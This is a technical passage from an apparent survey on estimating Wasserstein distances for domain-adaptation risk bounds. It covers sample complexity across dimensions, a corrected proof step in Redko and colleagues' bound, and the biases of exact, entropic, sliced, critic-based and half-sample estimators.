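The dimension determines which level contributes the most. At d = 1, each level contributes about 0.7 times as much as the one before, so the coarsest level dominates and the total is of order n^(-1/2). At d = 2, every level contributes 2/√n, and it takes about half of log₂ n levels to bring the remainder down to 1/√n, which is where the logarithm comes from. At d = 3, each level contributes 1.4 times as much as the one before, so the finest level dominates. It is best to stop at about n cells, or one per sample point. The cells then have side n^(-1/d), and the last level and the remainder each contribute a small multiple of that.

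The logarithmic factor at d = 2 is slightly too large for the uniform distribution on a square, where the true order is √(log n / n). Fournier and Guillin say it is unclear whether the same improvement is possible for all distributions.

Unbounded inputs such as incomes can add another error. If the probability of a value above x falls like x^(-q), about 1/n of the mass lies beyond n^(1/q). A sample of n often has no points there, so that mass has to travel a distance of order n^(1/q), which adds a term of order n^(-(q−1)/q). With q = 1.5 this term is of order n^(-1/3), which shrinks more slowly than n^(-1/2) even for a single feature. Fournier and Guillin show that the term is negligible if the distribution has a finite moment of order above 2 for d = 1 or 2, and above d/(d − 1) in higher dimensions.

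### A million points

A convergence rate does not give the error for a particular sample size unless its constants are known. Fournier (2022) repeats the partition argument in *Convergence of the empirical measure in expected Wasserstein distance*, keeping the constants small. For any distribution on the unit cube, with distances measured in the maximum norm, e_n is at most 3.72/n^(1/3) at d = 3, 2.09/n^(1/5) at d = 5 and 1.98/n^(1/100) at d = 100. The table compares these upper bounds for a million points with the lower limit derived above for the uniform distribution.

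| d | Fournier's guarantee, n = 1,000,000 | Smallest possible value for the uniform distribution |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0024 | 0.00000025 |
| 2 | 0.011 | 0.00033 |
| 3 | 0.037 | 0.0038 |
| 5 | 0.13 | 0.026 |
| 9 | 0.39 | 0.097 |
| 100 | 1.7 | 0.43 |

No two points of the cube are more than 1 apart in this norm, so W1 cannot exceed 1 and the guarantee at d = 100 is vacuous. The lower limit shows that the true distance is also large, since even the best placement of a million points is at least 0.43 from the uniform distribution. Fournier compares his constants with a known limit for large samples and finds them at most about 5.6 times too large for d ≥ 4.

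At d = 3, 37.2³ (about 51,000) points are enough to guarantee an error of 0.1. At d = 100, the same guarantee takes 19.8^100 (about 5 × 10^129) points, and the lower limit for the uniform distribution is still 3 × 10^69. Halving the error multiplies the sample size by 2^d, which is 8 at d = 3 and about 10^30 at d = 100.

In a risk bound, this error looks like distribution shift. Suppose both domains are uniform on the 100-dimensional cube, so there is no shift, the hypotheses have Lipschitz constant K = 0.5, and each sample has a million points. The plug-in estimate of W1 still averages at least 0.43, so the shift term 2K·W1 adds at least 0.43 to the bound on average.

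### Intrinsic dimension

Real inputs rarely fill the space that their coordinates define. In the earlier example, each 784-pixel image has a single vertical white line. If the line is equally likely to be in any of 28 columns, the distribution consists of 28 points, each 7.48 from all the others, and a sample can only get their proportions wrong. With 10,000 images, W1 between the sample and the distribution averages about 0.155, or 2% of the distance between two images. At a rate of n^(-1/784), 10,000 images would barely reduce W1.

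In the partition argument, cells that the distribution never reaches add nothing to the bound, so the bound depends on how fast the number of occupied cells grows as the cells shrink. Weed and Bach use this growth rate to define dimension. They count the balls of diameter ε needed to cover the distribution, apart from a small fraction of its mass, which for W1 can be as large as ε^(s/(s−2)). If the count is at most ε^(-s) for all small ε, with s above 2, then e_n is at most of order n^(-1/s), however many coordinates the data have. They also prove a lower bound with essentially the same exponent for data spread with a density over a smooth s-dimensional surface.

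*Understanding Generalization from Embedding Dimension and Distributional Convergence* (Yu, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier studies which consistently found that the representations of modern networks concentrate near low-dimensional sets. This makes W1 between representations more practical to estimate than W1 between raw inputs. With n = 1,000,000 points, n^(-1/5) is 0.06 and n^(-1/100) is 0.87, so W1 is far easier to estimate for a representation with 100 features and intrinsic dimension 5 than for a full 100-dimensional one.

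Intrinsic dimension can also change with scale, so a rate measured on small samples may not continue on larger ones. Suppose the data form 10 tight clusters of radius 0.001 in a space of diameter 1. From a distance they look like 10 points, and Weed and Bach prove that e_n is at most 12√(10/n) for samples of up to 2.5 million, at which size the bound is 0.024. If the data fill each cluster in 100 dimensions, the rate eventually slows to n^(-1/100). But the slow part of the error comes from moving mass within clusters, so it is at most 0.002, the diameter of a cluster. Similarly, data within 0.01 of a four-dimensional surface can behave like four-dimensional data up to about 1.2 million points.

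### Bias without variance

Replacing one of the n sample points moves mass 1/n by at most the diameter D of the space, so it changes W1 between the sample and its distribution by at most D/n. McDiarmid's inequality, which applies to functions that no single observation can change much, then limits how far W1 is likely to be from its average. For D = 1, Weed and Bach show that W1 exceeds its average by more than t with probability at most exp(−2nt²). The same bound holds for falling more than t below the average, and it does not depend on the dimension.

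For a million points, W1 has at most a 5% chance of exceeding its average by more than 0.0012, but that average is at least 0.43 for the uniform distribution at d = 100. Twenty fresh pairs of samples from two identical domains of this kind would give nearly equal estimates, all around 0.43 or higher, although the true distance is zero. Almost all of the error is bias, so averaging the estimates would not help, and error bars based on their spread would be misleadingly small.

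In *Estimation of Wasserstein distances in the Spiked Transport Model*, Niles-Weed and Rigollet (2019) prove a similar result for inputs that may be unbounded but whose distribution has tails no heavier than a Gaussian's. The fluctuations are again of order n^(-1/2) in every dimension.

### The sample version of the Redko bound

Redko and colleagues state a version of their bound with the plug-in estimate in place of W1. With probability at least 1 − δ, for every hypothesis,

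R_T(h) ≤ R_S(h) + W1(P̂_S, P̂_T) + √(2 ln(1/δ)/ς) · (1/√n_S + 1/√n_T) + λ,

where n_S and n_T are the sample sizes and ς is a constant below √2. The only allowance for sampling is of order n^(-1/2), whatever the dimension. This looks incompatible with a plug-in error of order n^(-1/d), and one step of the proof is indeed wrong.

The proof uses the triangle inequality to replace W1(P_S, P_T) with

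W1(P_S, P̂_S) + W1(P̂_S, P̂_T) + W1(P̂_T, P_T),

and then bounds the first and last terms with a theorem from Bolley, Guillin and Villani, in *Quantitative concentration inequalities for empirical measures on non-compact spaces*. In the notation of Redko and colleagues, the theorem limits the probability that W1(P, P̂) exceeds a deviation ε to exp(−ςnε²/2), provided that

n ≥ N₀ · max(ε^(-(d′+2)), 1),

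where d′ is any number above d and N₀ is a constant that depends on the distribution and on d′. Redko and colleagues set the probability equal to δ and solve for the deviation, which gives ε = √(2 ln(1/δ)/(ςn)). This ε shrinks like n^(-1/2), so ε^(-(d′+2)) grows like n^(1 + d′/2), which is faster than n. For a fixed δ the condition therefore fails for every large sample. In their theorem, however, the condition has δ where it should have ε. Since δ does not change with n, every large sample appears to qualify.

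Dudley's lower bound shows that the resulting step is false, not just unproved. With δ = 0.05 and ς = 1.4, the step implies that W1(P_S, P̂_S) is below 2.07/√n with probability at least 95%. But if the source is uniform on the three-dimensional unit cube, its W1 distance from any sample of n points is at least 0.375/n^(1/3). These bounds contradict each other once n exceeds about 28,000. At a billion points, the step limits the distance to 0.000065, while the smallest possible distance is 0.000375. The same conflict arises whenever the source has a density and d is above 2. Redko and colleagues use the kernel distance as ground cost, but this doesn't remove the conflict for a Gaussian kernel, because on a bounded region the kernel distance is at least a fixed fraction of the ordinary distance.

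When used correctly, the theorem of Bolley and colleagues applies only to deviations larger than about n^(-1/(d+2)), and they did not know whether the 2 in the exponent was necessary. Fournier and Guillin improve on this by showing that, for distributions with light tails and d above 2, the probability that W1(P, P̂) exceeds x is at most C·exp(−c·n·x^d) for x up to 1. This gives deviations of order n^(-1/d), in agreement with Dudley. Redko and colleagues cite this stronger result but prefer the older one "for the ease of reading".

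Even so, the inequality that they set out to prove can be rescued, because an upper bound on target risk needs protection in one direction only. The plug-in estimate must not fall far below the true distance, but it may be too high. Let f again be the 1-Lipschitz function that attains W1(P_S, P_T). It depends on the two distributions and not on the samples, so Hoeffding's inequality applies to its sample means. The plug-in estimate is at least the difference between those means. Therefore, with probability at least 1 − δ,

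W1(P_S, P_T) ≤ W1(P̂_S, P̂_T) + D · √((1/n_S + 1/n_T) · ln(1/δ)/2).

This holds in any dimension and for any sample size, as long as the diameter D is finite. For a Gaussian kernel, D is at most √2, which gives a smaller sampling term than Redko and colleagues do. Their inequality is therefore true in this case, though not for the reason they give, and it doesn't need their condition on the sample size. At d = 100 and δ = 0.05, that condition would require more than 10^132 × N₀ examples.

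The repair does not remove the effect of dimension, which remains in W1(P̂_S, P̂_T). The bound is valid, but it can exceed the version with the true W1 by an amount of order n^(-1/d). A large plug-in estimate also does not show that the domains differ. At d = 100 and a million points, an estimate of 0.43 is compatible with no shift.

Shen and colleagues prove their bound for the true distributions and say that a sample version follows as in the earlier paper. That version therefore contains the same false step, and the same repair works, with the sampling term multiplied by 2K.

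With a kernel, the MMD bound is never looser than the Wasserstein bound for the true distributions, and it is also much easier to estimate. The MMD between a distribution and a sample of n points from it is the distance between a mean and a sample mean in the RKHS. For a Gaussian kernel, this distance averages at most 1/√n, or 0.001 for a million points, whatever the dimension of the data.

### Limits for every estimator

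Dudley's bound concerns the distance from a distribution to its sample. It leaves open whether some cleverer estimator of the single number W1(P_S, P_T) could beat the plug-in, for instance by subtracting the bias. Niles-Weed and Rigollet prove that no estimator can do so by much in the worst case. If d is above 2, then for every estimator there is a pair of distributions on the unit cube for which its average error is at least

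c · (n log n)^(-1/d),

where c depends only on d. The best earlier lower bound was of order n^(-3/(2d)), which left room for a real improvement. The new one differs from the plug-in's n^(-1/d) only by a power of the logarithm, and at d = 100 and a million points that factor is 0.97.

The proof reduces the problem to estimating total variation (TV). On a grid of m points with spacing of about m^(-1/d), any mass that moves must travel at least one grid spacing, so W1 is at least the spacing times TV. Estimating TV between two unknown distributions on m points takes about m/log m examples. So n examples are too few to reliably tell similar from dissimilar distributions on a grid of about n log n points, whose spacing is about (n log n)^(-1/d).

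This applies to the hardest pair of distributions, and a learner who knows more about the shift can estimate the distance more accurately. For example, if the learner knows that the target is a translation of the source, it only has to estimate the distance between the two means, which equals W1. For inputs with standard deviation 1 in each of 100 directions, a million points from each distribution determine the difference in means to within about 0.014.

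Niles-Weed and Rigollet study a more general case, in which the two distributions differ only within an unknown subspace of dimension k. Their estimator projects both samples onto every k-dimensional subspace and takes the largest W1 between the projections. Up to constants, its error is the k-dimensional rate plus √(d log n / n). For k = 1, d = 100 and a million points, these two terms are 0.001 and 0.037. The estimator is hard to compute because there are infinitely many subspaces to search. Niles-Weed and Rigollet prove that any algorithm that accesses the data only through approximate averages needs a number of queries exponential in d, and they conjecture that every computationally efficient method suffers from the curse of dimensionality. These limits also apply to the practical corrections to the plug-in estimator covered in the next section.

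### The source risk is easier to estimate

The bounds also contain the source risk, which one has to estimate from a sample. By duality, W1(P_S, P̂_S) is the largest gap between true and sample means over all 1-Lipschitz functions. Estimating the source risk involves only the losses of the hypotheses the learner might choose, which can be a far smaller set of functions.

For a single hypothesis fixed in advance and a loss between 0 and 1, Hoeffding's inequality guarantees with 95% confidence that the true risk exceeds the empirical risk by at most 0.0012, given a million examples. This bound does not depend on the dimension of the inputs. Learning requires a guarantee for a whole class of hypotheses, but that guarantee can also be independent of dimension. For example, if the class is all linear functions with Lipschitz constant at most K, on inputs of Euclidean norm at most 1, the largest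 gap between true and sample means is K times the distance between the true and sample mean inputs. This gap is on average at most K/√n, or 0.0005 for K = 0.5 and a million points. If the class instead contains every function on the 100-dimensional cube with Lipschitz constant at most 0.5 in the maximum norm, the largest gap is 0.5 × W1 between the true distribution and the sample. For uniform inputs, this gap is at least 0.22. Assuming that hypotheses are K-Lipschitz therefore does not by itself make the source risk easy to estimate.

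Yu and colleagues bound the gap between true and empirical risk for a fixed trained network, with no distribution shift, by a sum that includes a multiple of n^(-1/s), where n is the number of examples and s is slightly above the intrinsic dimension of one of the network's representations. They offer this as an explanation of why networks with low-dimensional representations tend to generalise well. But a bound for a fixed network doesn't need to depend on the dimension. With s = 10 and a million examples, n^(-1/s) is 0.25 before any constants, whereas Hoeffding's inequality gives 0.0012 for the same network if the loss lies between 0 and 1. The theorem also doesn't cover the interesting gap, which is the one on the training data, because the network depends on those data. Their experiments nevertheless measure the empirical risk on the training set.

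The two sampling costs can now go into one bound. For a loss between 0 and 1, combining the ordinary bound on source risk with the repaired inequality for W1 gives, with probability at least 1 − 2δ,

R_T(h) ≤ R̂_S(h) + C_n + 3√(ln(2/δ)/(2n_S))
 + 2K · [ W1(P̂_S, P̂_T) + D · √((1/n_S + 1/n_T) · ln(1/δ)/2) ] + λ.

With a million points from each domain, δ = 0.05, K = 0.5 and D = 1, the square-root term in the first line is 0.004 and the one in the second adds 0.002. For identical uniform domains at d = 100, the plug-in distance adds at least 0.43 on average. Some bounds for robust learning avoid this increase because they do not require an estimate of W1 over all Lipschitz functions.

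## Computing and correcting the estimate

A risk bound remains valid if W1 is overestimated but may fail if it is underestimated. The bound holds with the plug-in distance W1(P̂_S, P̂_T) plus the small sampling term from the repaired inequality, so it also holds if a larger value replaces the plug-in distance. Methods that construct a coupling of the two samples give an upper bound on the plug-in distance, while, by duality, those that construct a 1-Lipschitz function give a lower bound.

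### Exact linear programming

Solving the linear programme for the optimal coupling gives the exact plug-in distance. For n points from each domain, the programme has n² unknowns, the entries of an n-by-n table. Standard solvers take time roughly proportional to n³, so doubling n makes them take about eight times as long. Memory is also a limit, because the table has 100 million entries for 10,000 points per domain and a trillion for a million points, which is 8 terabytes at 8 bytes per entry. Sorting avoids these problems only on the real line.

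An exact solution does not reduce sampling error. Stanczuk, Etmann and colleagues (2021), in *Wasserstein GANs Work Because They Fail (to Approximate the Wasserstein Distance)*, measured the distance between pairs of samples from the same 20-dimensional Gaussian, using up to 10,000 points per sample. Extrapolating, they estimated that bringing the distance down to 0.1 would take more than 10^20 points. They chose 20 dimensions because other researchers had estimated roughly that intrinsic dimension for two common image collections.

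A faster option is to split the samples into batches of m points, solve each batch exactly and average the results. Montesuma, Bendou and Gartrell (2025), in *Wasserstein Gradient Flows for Scalable and Regularized Barycenter Computation*, use batches to compute an average of several distributions, and report speedups of 2 to 50 times over methods that use all the points at once. The batch couplings together form a coupling of the full samples, so the batch average is never below the full plug-in distance, and its upward error is larger than that of the plug-in distance.

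This extra bias can also change which of two domains looks closer. Suppose 60% of the target inputs are at 1 and the rest at 0. One source has exactly the same distribution, and another has all its inputs at 1. The true distances are 0 and 0.4. With batches of a single point, the average distances are 2 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.48 and 0.4, so the wrong source looks closer. Stanczuk and colleagues found the same effect with images, where batches of real images were further from the data, on average, than a set of cluster centres.

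### Entropic transport and the Sinkhorn updates

Entropic optimal transport, which Chen and Xia use to define input shift, replaces the linear programme with repeated rescaling of a table. The coupling that minimises E[c(X, X′)] + β·KL has entries of the form

(row factor) × exp(−c(x, x′)/β) × (column factor).

The Sinkhorn algorithm finds the factors iteratively. It scales each column to the correct target mass, which disturbs the row totals, then scales each row to the correct source mass, which disturbs the column totals. It repeats these steps until both sets of totals are correct.

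For example, let the source have mass 0.5 at 0 and 0.5 at 1, and the target 0.25 at 0 and 0.75 at 1. A quarter of the mass has to move a distance of 1, so W1 is 0.25. With β = 0.5, the starting entries are 1 for mass that stays in place and exp(−2) ≈ 0.135 for mass that moves.

| Step | 0 to 0 | 0 to 1 | 1 to 0 | 1 to 1 | Source totals | Target totals | Average distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
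| Iteration 1, columns | 0.220 | 0.089 | 0.030 | 0.661 | 0.310, 0.690 | 0.250, 0.750 | 0.119 |
| Iteration 1, rows | 0.356 | 0.144 | 0.022 | 0.478 | 0.500, 0.500 | 0.377, 0.623 | 0.166 |
| Iteration 2, columns | 0.236 | 0.174 | 0.014 | 0.576 | 0.410, 0.590 | 0.250, 0.750 | 0.188 |
| Iteration 2, rows | 0.288 | 0.212 | 0.012 | 0.488 | 0.500, 0.500 | 0.300, 0.700 | 0.224 |
| Limit | 0.242 | 0.258 | 0.008 | 0.492 | 0.500, 0.500 | 0.250, 0.750 | 0.267 |

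In the limit, the average distance is 0.267 and the penalty adds 0.087, so W_β is 0.353. Both 0.267 and 0.353 are above 0.25, as they must be. After two iterations, the average distance is only 0.224, which is too low. The table is not yet a coupling, because it assigns 0.300 to the target point at 0 instead of 0.250. Stopping early can therefore produce an underestimate, which the method otherwise avoids. To correct this, we add the surplus mass multiplied by the distance it must move, here 0.050 × 1, which gives 0.274.

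For two samples of n points each, the KL penalty raises W_β above the plug-in distance by at most β ln n, because the best one-to-one matching has a KL penalty of ln n. For n = 10,000, this bound is 0.009 at β = 0.001 and 1.84 at β = 0.2.

Each iteration takes about n² operations, and Montesuma and colleagues point out that graphics processors can run these in parallel. A smaller β needs more iterations. Chen and Xia timed their whole procedure, which solves several such problems, on 10,000 points from each domain. It took 15.1 seconds at β = 0.001 and 6.8 seconds at β = 0.2.

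### Distances that are smaller than W1

Because W_β is positive even between a distribution and itself, it is common to subtract the self-distances. The result is the Sinkhorn divergence:

SD_β(P_S, P_T) = W_β(P_S, P_T) − ½W_β(P_S, P_S) − ½W_β(P_T, P_T).

The Sinkhorn divergence is zero for identical distributions. It tends to W1 as β shrinks, and to half the squared MMD with kernel −c(x, x′) as β grows. Montesuma and colleagues use the same name for entropic transport without subtracting the self-transport terms.

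Subtracting the self-distances turns an overestimate of W1 into an underestimate. If we take the coupling that attains W_β(P_S, P_S) and move its second endpoint to the target by an optimal W1 plan, the average distance grows by at most W1 and the KL penalty cannot increase, so W_β(P_S, P_T) ≤ W_β(P_S, P_S) + W1. The same argument applies starting from P_T, and averaging the two inequalities gives SD_β ≤ W1. In the two-point example the self-distances are 0.283 and 0.227, so the divergence is 0.353 − 0.142 − 0.113 = 0.099, well under half of W1.

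The Sinkhorn divergence is attractive for its sample complexity. *Sample Complexity of Sinkhorn Divergences* (Genevay, Chizat and colleagues, 2019) proves that for smooth ground costs on a bounded domain, the sampling error of W_β falls like n^(-1/2) in every dimension. But the constant contains the factors exp(κ/β) and β^(-d/2), where κ depends on the size and slope of the cost. For a domain of diameter 1 and a cost with size and slope at most 1, κ is 3. At β = 0.2, the first factor is then about 3 million, and in 100 dimensions the second is about 10^35. The theorem also doesn't cover the ordinary distance as ground cost, because that distance is not smooth where x = x′. Increasing β makes the estimate more reliable, but it also moves the quantity being estimated further below W1.

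Sliced distances are also faster to compute, but they are generally smaller than the full distance. The sliced W1 projects both samples onto a random direction, computes W1 on that line by sorting, and averages over many directions. Each direction takes about n log n operations and has a one-dimensional sampling error. Projection never increases the distance between two points, so every projected W1 is at most the full W1. For a translation by t in 100 dimensions, a random direction captures on average only about 8% of the full W1, which is ‖t‖.

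Unlike the average, the largest projected distance equals the Wasserstein-1 distance ‖t‖ for a translation, but it can be smaller for other shifts. Suppose the source has equal mass at (1, 0) and (−1, 0), and the target at (0, 1) and (0, −1). Every point must move the same distance, so the Wasserstein-1 distance is √2 ≈ 1.41. The largest projected distance is 1, and the average over directions is 0.53.

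A projected distance is still safe if every hypothesis in the class depends on the input only through that projection, because the disagreement between two hypotheses then depends only on the projection. *Variational Principles and Machine Learning* (2026) uses a similar one-dimensional projection to bound the error of a validation loss, and the bound does not depend on the dimension. Restricting the hypothesis class in this way may increase λ in the template.

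### Neural critics

For large collections of images, people often estimate W1 by training a neural network f to maximise the dual objective, E_T[f] − E_S[f]. The method comes from Wasserstein GANs, image generators trained against such a network, called the critic. Training uses one small batch at a time and needs no n-by-n table, but it is difficult to keep the critic 1-Lipschitz.

The most popular approach is a gradient penalty. The critic maximises

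E_T[f] − E_S[f] − η·E[(‖∇f(r)‖ − 1)²],

where r is a random point on the line between a random source input and a random target input. The reason for the target slope of 1 is that the best 1-Lipschitz function has exactly that slope along the lines between coupled points. Since the optimal coupling is unknown, the penalty uses independent pairs instead.

The penalty discourages steep slopes without forbidding them, so even a perfectly trained critic can overestimate the distance. If all the source mass is at 0 and all the target mass is at t, a critic with slope s between them gains s·t and incurs a penalty of η(s − 1)², so the best slope is 1 + t/(2η). For t = 40 and the usual η = 10, the slope is 3 and the critic's estimate is 120, although the true distance is 40. Milne (2021), in *Wasserstein GANs with Gradient Penalty Compute Congested Transport*, proved that the maximum of the penalised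 objective is in general the cost of a different transport problem, in which moving mass along crowded routes costs more. In the example, this cost is 80.

Dividing the critic's value by its steepest slope corrects the overshoot here, since 120/3 is 40. Stanczuk and colleagues applied this correction in tests on two fixed sets of 10,000 images from CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs. They used linear programming to find that W1 between the sets was 41.21, then trained critics on the same sets for 300,000 updates. The corrected estimates were about ten times too small over a range of network designs, learning rates, batch sizes and penalty strengths. The true shortfall could be larger, because the steepest slope they observed, which they used for the correction, may be less than the steepest slope anywhere.

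This test measures how well a critic fits two finite sets. If both sets were random draws from the same collection, the distance between the underlying distributions was zero and 41.21 was entirely sampling error. The critics would then have been closer to the true distance than the exact solver, but only because they failed to fit the samples. A second test avoids this ambiguity. Stanczuk and colleagues trained a generator on a mixture of eight Gaussians in the plane, where 1,000 points are enough for an accurate plug-in estimate. At the end of training, W1 was 6.92 times the critic's corrected value.

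Korotin, Kolesov and Burnaev (2022), in *Kantorovich Strikes Back! Wasserstein GANs are not Optimal Transport?*, avoided sampling error in the reference value by constructing distributions with a known W1. They chose a 1-Lipschitz function made of many cones,

u(x) = the smallest value of ‖x − a_i‖ + b_i over i,

and moved each point straight towards the tip of its cone. Along such a line u falls by exactly the distance moved. The average fall in u therefore equals the average distance, and since the first is a lower bound on W1 and the second an upper bound, both equal W1. They built pairs like this in 2 to 128 dimensions, with 4 to 256 cones, and also for images with 3,072 and 12,288 coordinates.

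Korotin and colleagues tested ten neural methods. Every method's estimates were too high on some pairs of distributions and too low on others, usually by a notable amount, and they conclude that none is a precise estimator of W1. Exact transport between samples of 4,096 points gave accurate estimates only in low dimensions, and estimates that were far too high in the rest. The critics' gradients were more accurate than their estimates of the distance. On the face images, the gradients of critics trained with the gradient penalty had a cosine similarity above 0.9 with the true ones, which helps to explain why critics are useful for training features even when their distance estimates are wrong. The results come from single training runs, although Korotin and colleagues say that repeated runs mostly agreed.

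Five of the ten methods do not impose the slope limit. One of these uses a version of the dual objective that allows any function f. It pairs f on the source with a second function on the target, whose value at each target point x′ is the smallest value of c(x, x′) − f(x) over all x. In practice the search covers only the source points in the current batch, so the smallest value it finds is too high. Stanczuk and colleagues found that this method very closely matched the plug-in distance between batches of face images, so it also reproduces the upward bias of small batches. Korotin and colleagues found it badly biased in high dimensions.

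Other designs build the slope limit into the network. Spectral normalisation divides each weight matrix by its norm, so the product of the layer norms is at most 1. That product usually overstates the true constant, so the critic tends to be flatter than necessary. *Active Learning for Regression based on Wasserstein distance and GroupSort Neural Networks* (2024) notes that a critic from a restricted class may underestimate W1 by an unknown proportion, and instead uses networks whose activations sort their inputs. With suitable weights, these networks can approximate every 1-Lipschitz function, so the best of them attains W1, though training still has to find it. In tests by Korotin and colleagues, such networks recovered the gradient about as well as the gradient penalty did.

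More recent surveys report no solution. *An econometrician's guide to optimal transport* (2026) still describes the way the Lipschitz constraint is imposed on critics as unsatisfactory, and *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) warns that using the Wasserstein objective does not guarantee that a critic has found the best function.

If a critic is certain to be 1-Lipschitz, the difference between its means on fresh data from the two domains is a lower bound on the true W1, apart from a sampling error that does not depend on dimension. With 10,000 fresh points per domain and a diameter of 1, a difference above 0.017 shows with 95% confidence that the domains differ. A large plug-in distance cannot show this. However, a lower bound on W1 cannot be used to bound the target risk from above.

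### The half-sample correction

Chen and Xia try to remove the upward bias of the plug-in distance by measuring it. They split each sample into halves, S₁ and S₂ from the source and T₁ and T₂ from the target. Distances between domains contain both shift and sampling error, and distances between two halves of the same domain contain only sampling error. The corrected estimate is the square root of the absolute value of

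½W_β(S₁, T₁)² + ½W_β(S₂, T₂)² − ½W_β(S₁, S₂)² − ½W_β(T₁, T₂)².

Chen and Xia use all four terms in their explanation and proof, and the formula needs all four. If the domains are identical and all the distances are 10, the four terms cancel and the estimate is 0. Without the within-source term, the estimate would be √50, or about 7.1.

Suppose a shift raises the distances between domains from 10 to 10.2. The plug-in estimate hardly changes, but the corrected one rises from 0 to √(104.04 − 100), which is 2.0. The square root also magnifies noise. An error of 0.01 in one of four distances near 10 turns an estimate of 0 into 0.32.

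Chen and Xia tested the correction on Gaussians with β = 0.001. For two samples from the same standard Gaussian, the plug-in estimate grew with the dimension and larger samples barely reduced it, while the corrected estimate stayed close to the true value of zero. They then set d = 70 and shifted the target mean by t, so that the true W1 was ‖t‖. The corrected estimate remained accurate for every shift they tried.

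These tests suit the formula, because they change only the mean. If one adds t to every target point, the average squared distance under any coupling becomes

(old average) + ‖t‖² + 2⟨t, (target sample mean) − (source sample mean)⟩,

with both sample means taken before the move. The last term does not depend on the coupling, and it averages zero if the means were equal before the move. A translation therefore adds ‖t‖² to the squared W2 on average, and subtracting the within-domain terms leaves exactly ‖t‖². The formula uses W1 instead of W2, but at d = 70 this makes little difference. The distance between two independent standard Gaussian points is about 11.8, with a standard deviation of only about 1, so its mean and its root mean square nearly coincide.

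For other shifts, the correction can fail completely. Suppose there are a trillion possible emails, encoded so that any two different emails are a distance of 1 apart. The source is uniform on half of them and the target is uniform on the other half, so W1 is 1, the largest possible value. Samples of 10,000 emails per domain will almost certainly contain no repeats, so every half-sample is at distance 1 from every other. The four terms cancel, and the corrected estimate is 0. With K = 0.5, the shift term 2K·W1 should be 1, but the corrected estimate gives 0.

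If the two domains had been identical, the samples would still have contained no repeats and the estimate would again have been 0. The plug-in estimate is 1 in both cases, which is far too high for identical domains but safe. No estimator could tell the two cases apart from these distances. The worst-case limit of Niles-Weed and Rigollet comes from pairs of domains like these. Accurate results on translated Gaussians do not contradict that limit, because a translation changes only the mean, which is easy to estimate in any dimension.

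Chen and Xia prove a guarantee for their estimator, but it is of little use for samples of realistic size. Their theorem shows that the probability of an error above ε decays exponentially once the samples exceed some size N, but it does not give N as a function of ε and d. The proof takes N from the theorem of Bolley and colleagues, whose sample-size condition, described in the previous section, requires more than 10^93 × N₀ examples for ε = 0.1 and d = 70. The proof also bounds the sampling error of each of the four distances separately, without using the cancellation between these errors. The same argument would therefore give a similar guarantee for the uncorrected plug-in estimate, so Chen and Xia's theorem does not explain why the correction works on Gaussians.

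The guarantee covers only β = 0, but the Gaussian tests use β = 0.001 and the main experiments use β = 0.2. It cannot extend to positive β in its current form, because for identical domains the four terms cancel in the limit of large samples and the estimate tends to 0, while W_β is positive. Failing to converge to W_β is not a fault in itself, since the risk bound needs only W1. However, for positive β the estimate does not always converge to W1 either. In the two-point example with β = 0.5, its limit is 0.243, slightly below W1 = 0.25.

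Chen and Xia set β to 0.2 for speed. They had first checked, on the representations from one image task, that their estimate of input shift was stable for β between 0.001 and 0.2, with a coefficient of variation of about 1%. This check doesn't establish that the estimate is accurate, because the true distance was unknown.

They leave the concept-shift term S uncorrected, arguing that high dimension affects the distances more than the coupling. But their bound on the coupling's error grows with W1 between each domain and its own sample, so it also worsens with dimension. Label noise raises the estimate of S because the estimate compares single labels instead of label distributions. In a test with a true concept shift of 1, the estimate averaged 1.14 with label noise of standard deviation 0.5, and 5.73 with a standard deviation of 5.

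### The methods compared

In the table, n is the number of points per domain and m is the batch size. The direction of error is whether the estimate is above or below the true W1 on average over samples.

| Method | Cost | Direction of error | Dependence on dimension |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact linear programme | about n³ | upward, safe | bias up to order n^(-1/d) |
| Average over batches | about n·m² | upward, more than with all the points | bias up to order m^(-1/d) |
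| Entropic transport W_β | n² per iteration | upward once the updates converge; can be downward before | as for the linear programme when β is small |
| Sinkhorn divergence | n² per iteration, three problems | downward for the true distributions; either way for samples | n^(-1/2) for smooth costs, with a constant that explodes for small β and large d |
| Sliced W1 | n log n per direction | downward for the true distributions | small sampling error, but captures only about 0.8/√d of a translation |
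| Critic with gradient penalty | training a network on batches | either way | no useful guarantee; large errors even in the plane |
| 1-Lipschitz critic on fresh data | training a network on batches | downward | sampling error free of d; unknown shortfall from training |
| Half-sample correction | four problems with n/2 points | either way; can be 0 when W1 is at its maximum | accurate for translated Gaussians; worst case no better than about n^(-1/d) |

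## Training a model to reduce the distance

The bound R_S(h) + 2K·W1 + λ suggests that a learner with labelled source data and unlabelled target inputs should try to make W1 small. The learner can move the source points onto the target, or learn features that have similar distributions in the two domains. It can also choose a predictor so that the target inputs, paired with their predictions, lie close to the labelled source data. With any of these methods, the learner cannot observe λ, which may rise as W1 falls.

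### Moving the source points

Courty, Flamary and colleagues (2015), in *Optimal Transport for Domain Adaptation*, assume that an unknown transformation, such as a change of camera, changed the inputs but not their labels. They compute an optimal coupling of the source and target samples, then move each source point to the average of the target points it is coupled with, weighted by the mass it sends to each. If half of a point's mass goes to 1 and half to 3, the point moves to 2. They then train an ordinary classifier on the moved points with their original labels.

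Courty and colleagues chose the squared distance as the ground cost because it gave the best results on average. It also breaks ties that occur under the unsquared distance between moving every point in order and leaving overlapping points in place, which can matter for the labels. Suppose the source has negatives at 0 and positives at 1, and the target has negatives at 1 and positives at 2, all in equal numbers. Leaving the positives at 1 and moving the negatives to 2 gets every label wrong, and the total squared distance is twice that of moving every point by 1.

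More generally, let the target sample consist of the points Ax_i + b, where the x_i are the source points and A is a symmetric positive definite matrix. The optimal plan then pairs every point with its own image. Any other pairing, which sends x_i to the image of x_σ(i), raises the total squared distance by

Σ_i (x_i − x_σ(i))ᵀ A (x_i − x_σ(i)),

which is positive. Rotations are not of this form, and Courty and colleagues use them as a test. Their source consists of two interlocking crescents, one per class, and the target is the same shape after a rotation.

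Their main addition is a penalty that uses the source labels. It sums, over every target point and class, the Euclidean norm of the masses that the target point receives from source points of that class. If a target point receives 0.05 from each of two source points, the penalty is 0.071 when they share a class and 0.1 when they don't, so the plan tends to avoid mixing classes. An earlier version from 2014 used a similar but non-convex penalty, so its algorithm could stop at a plan that was only locally optimal.

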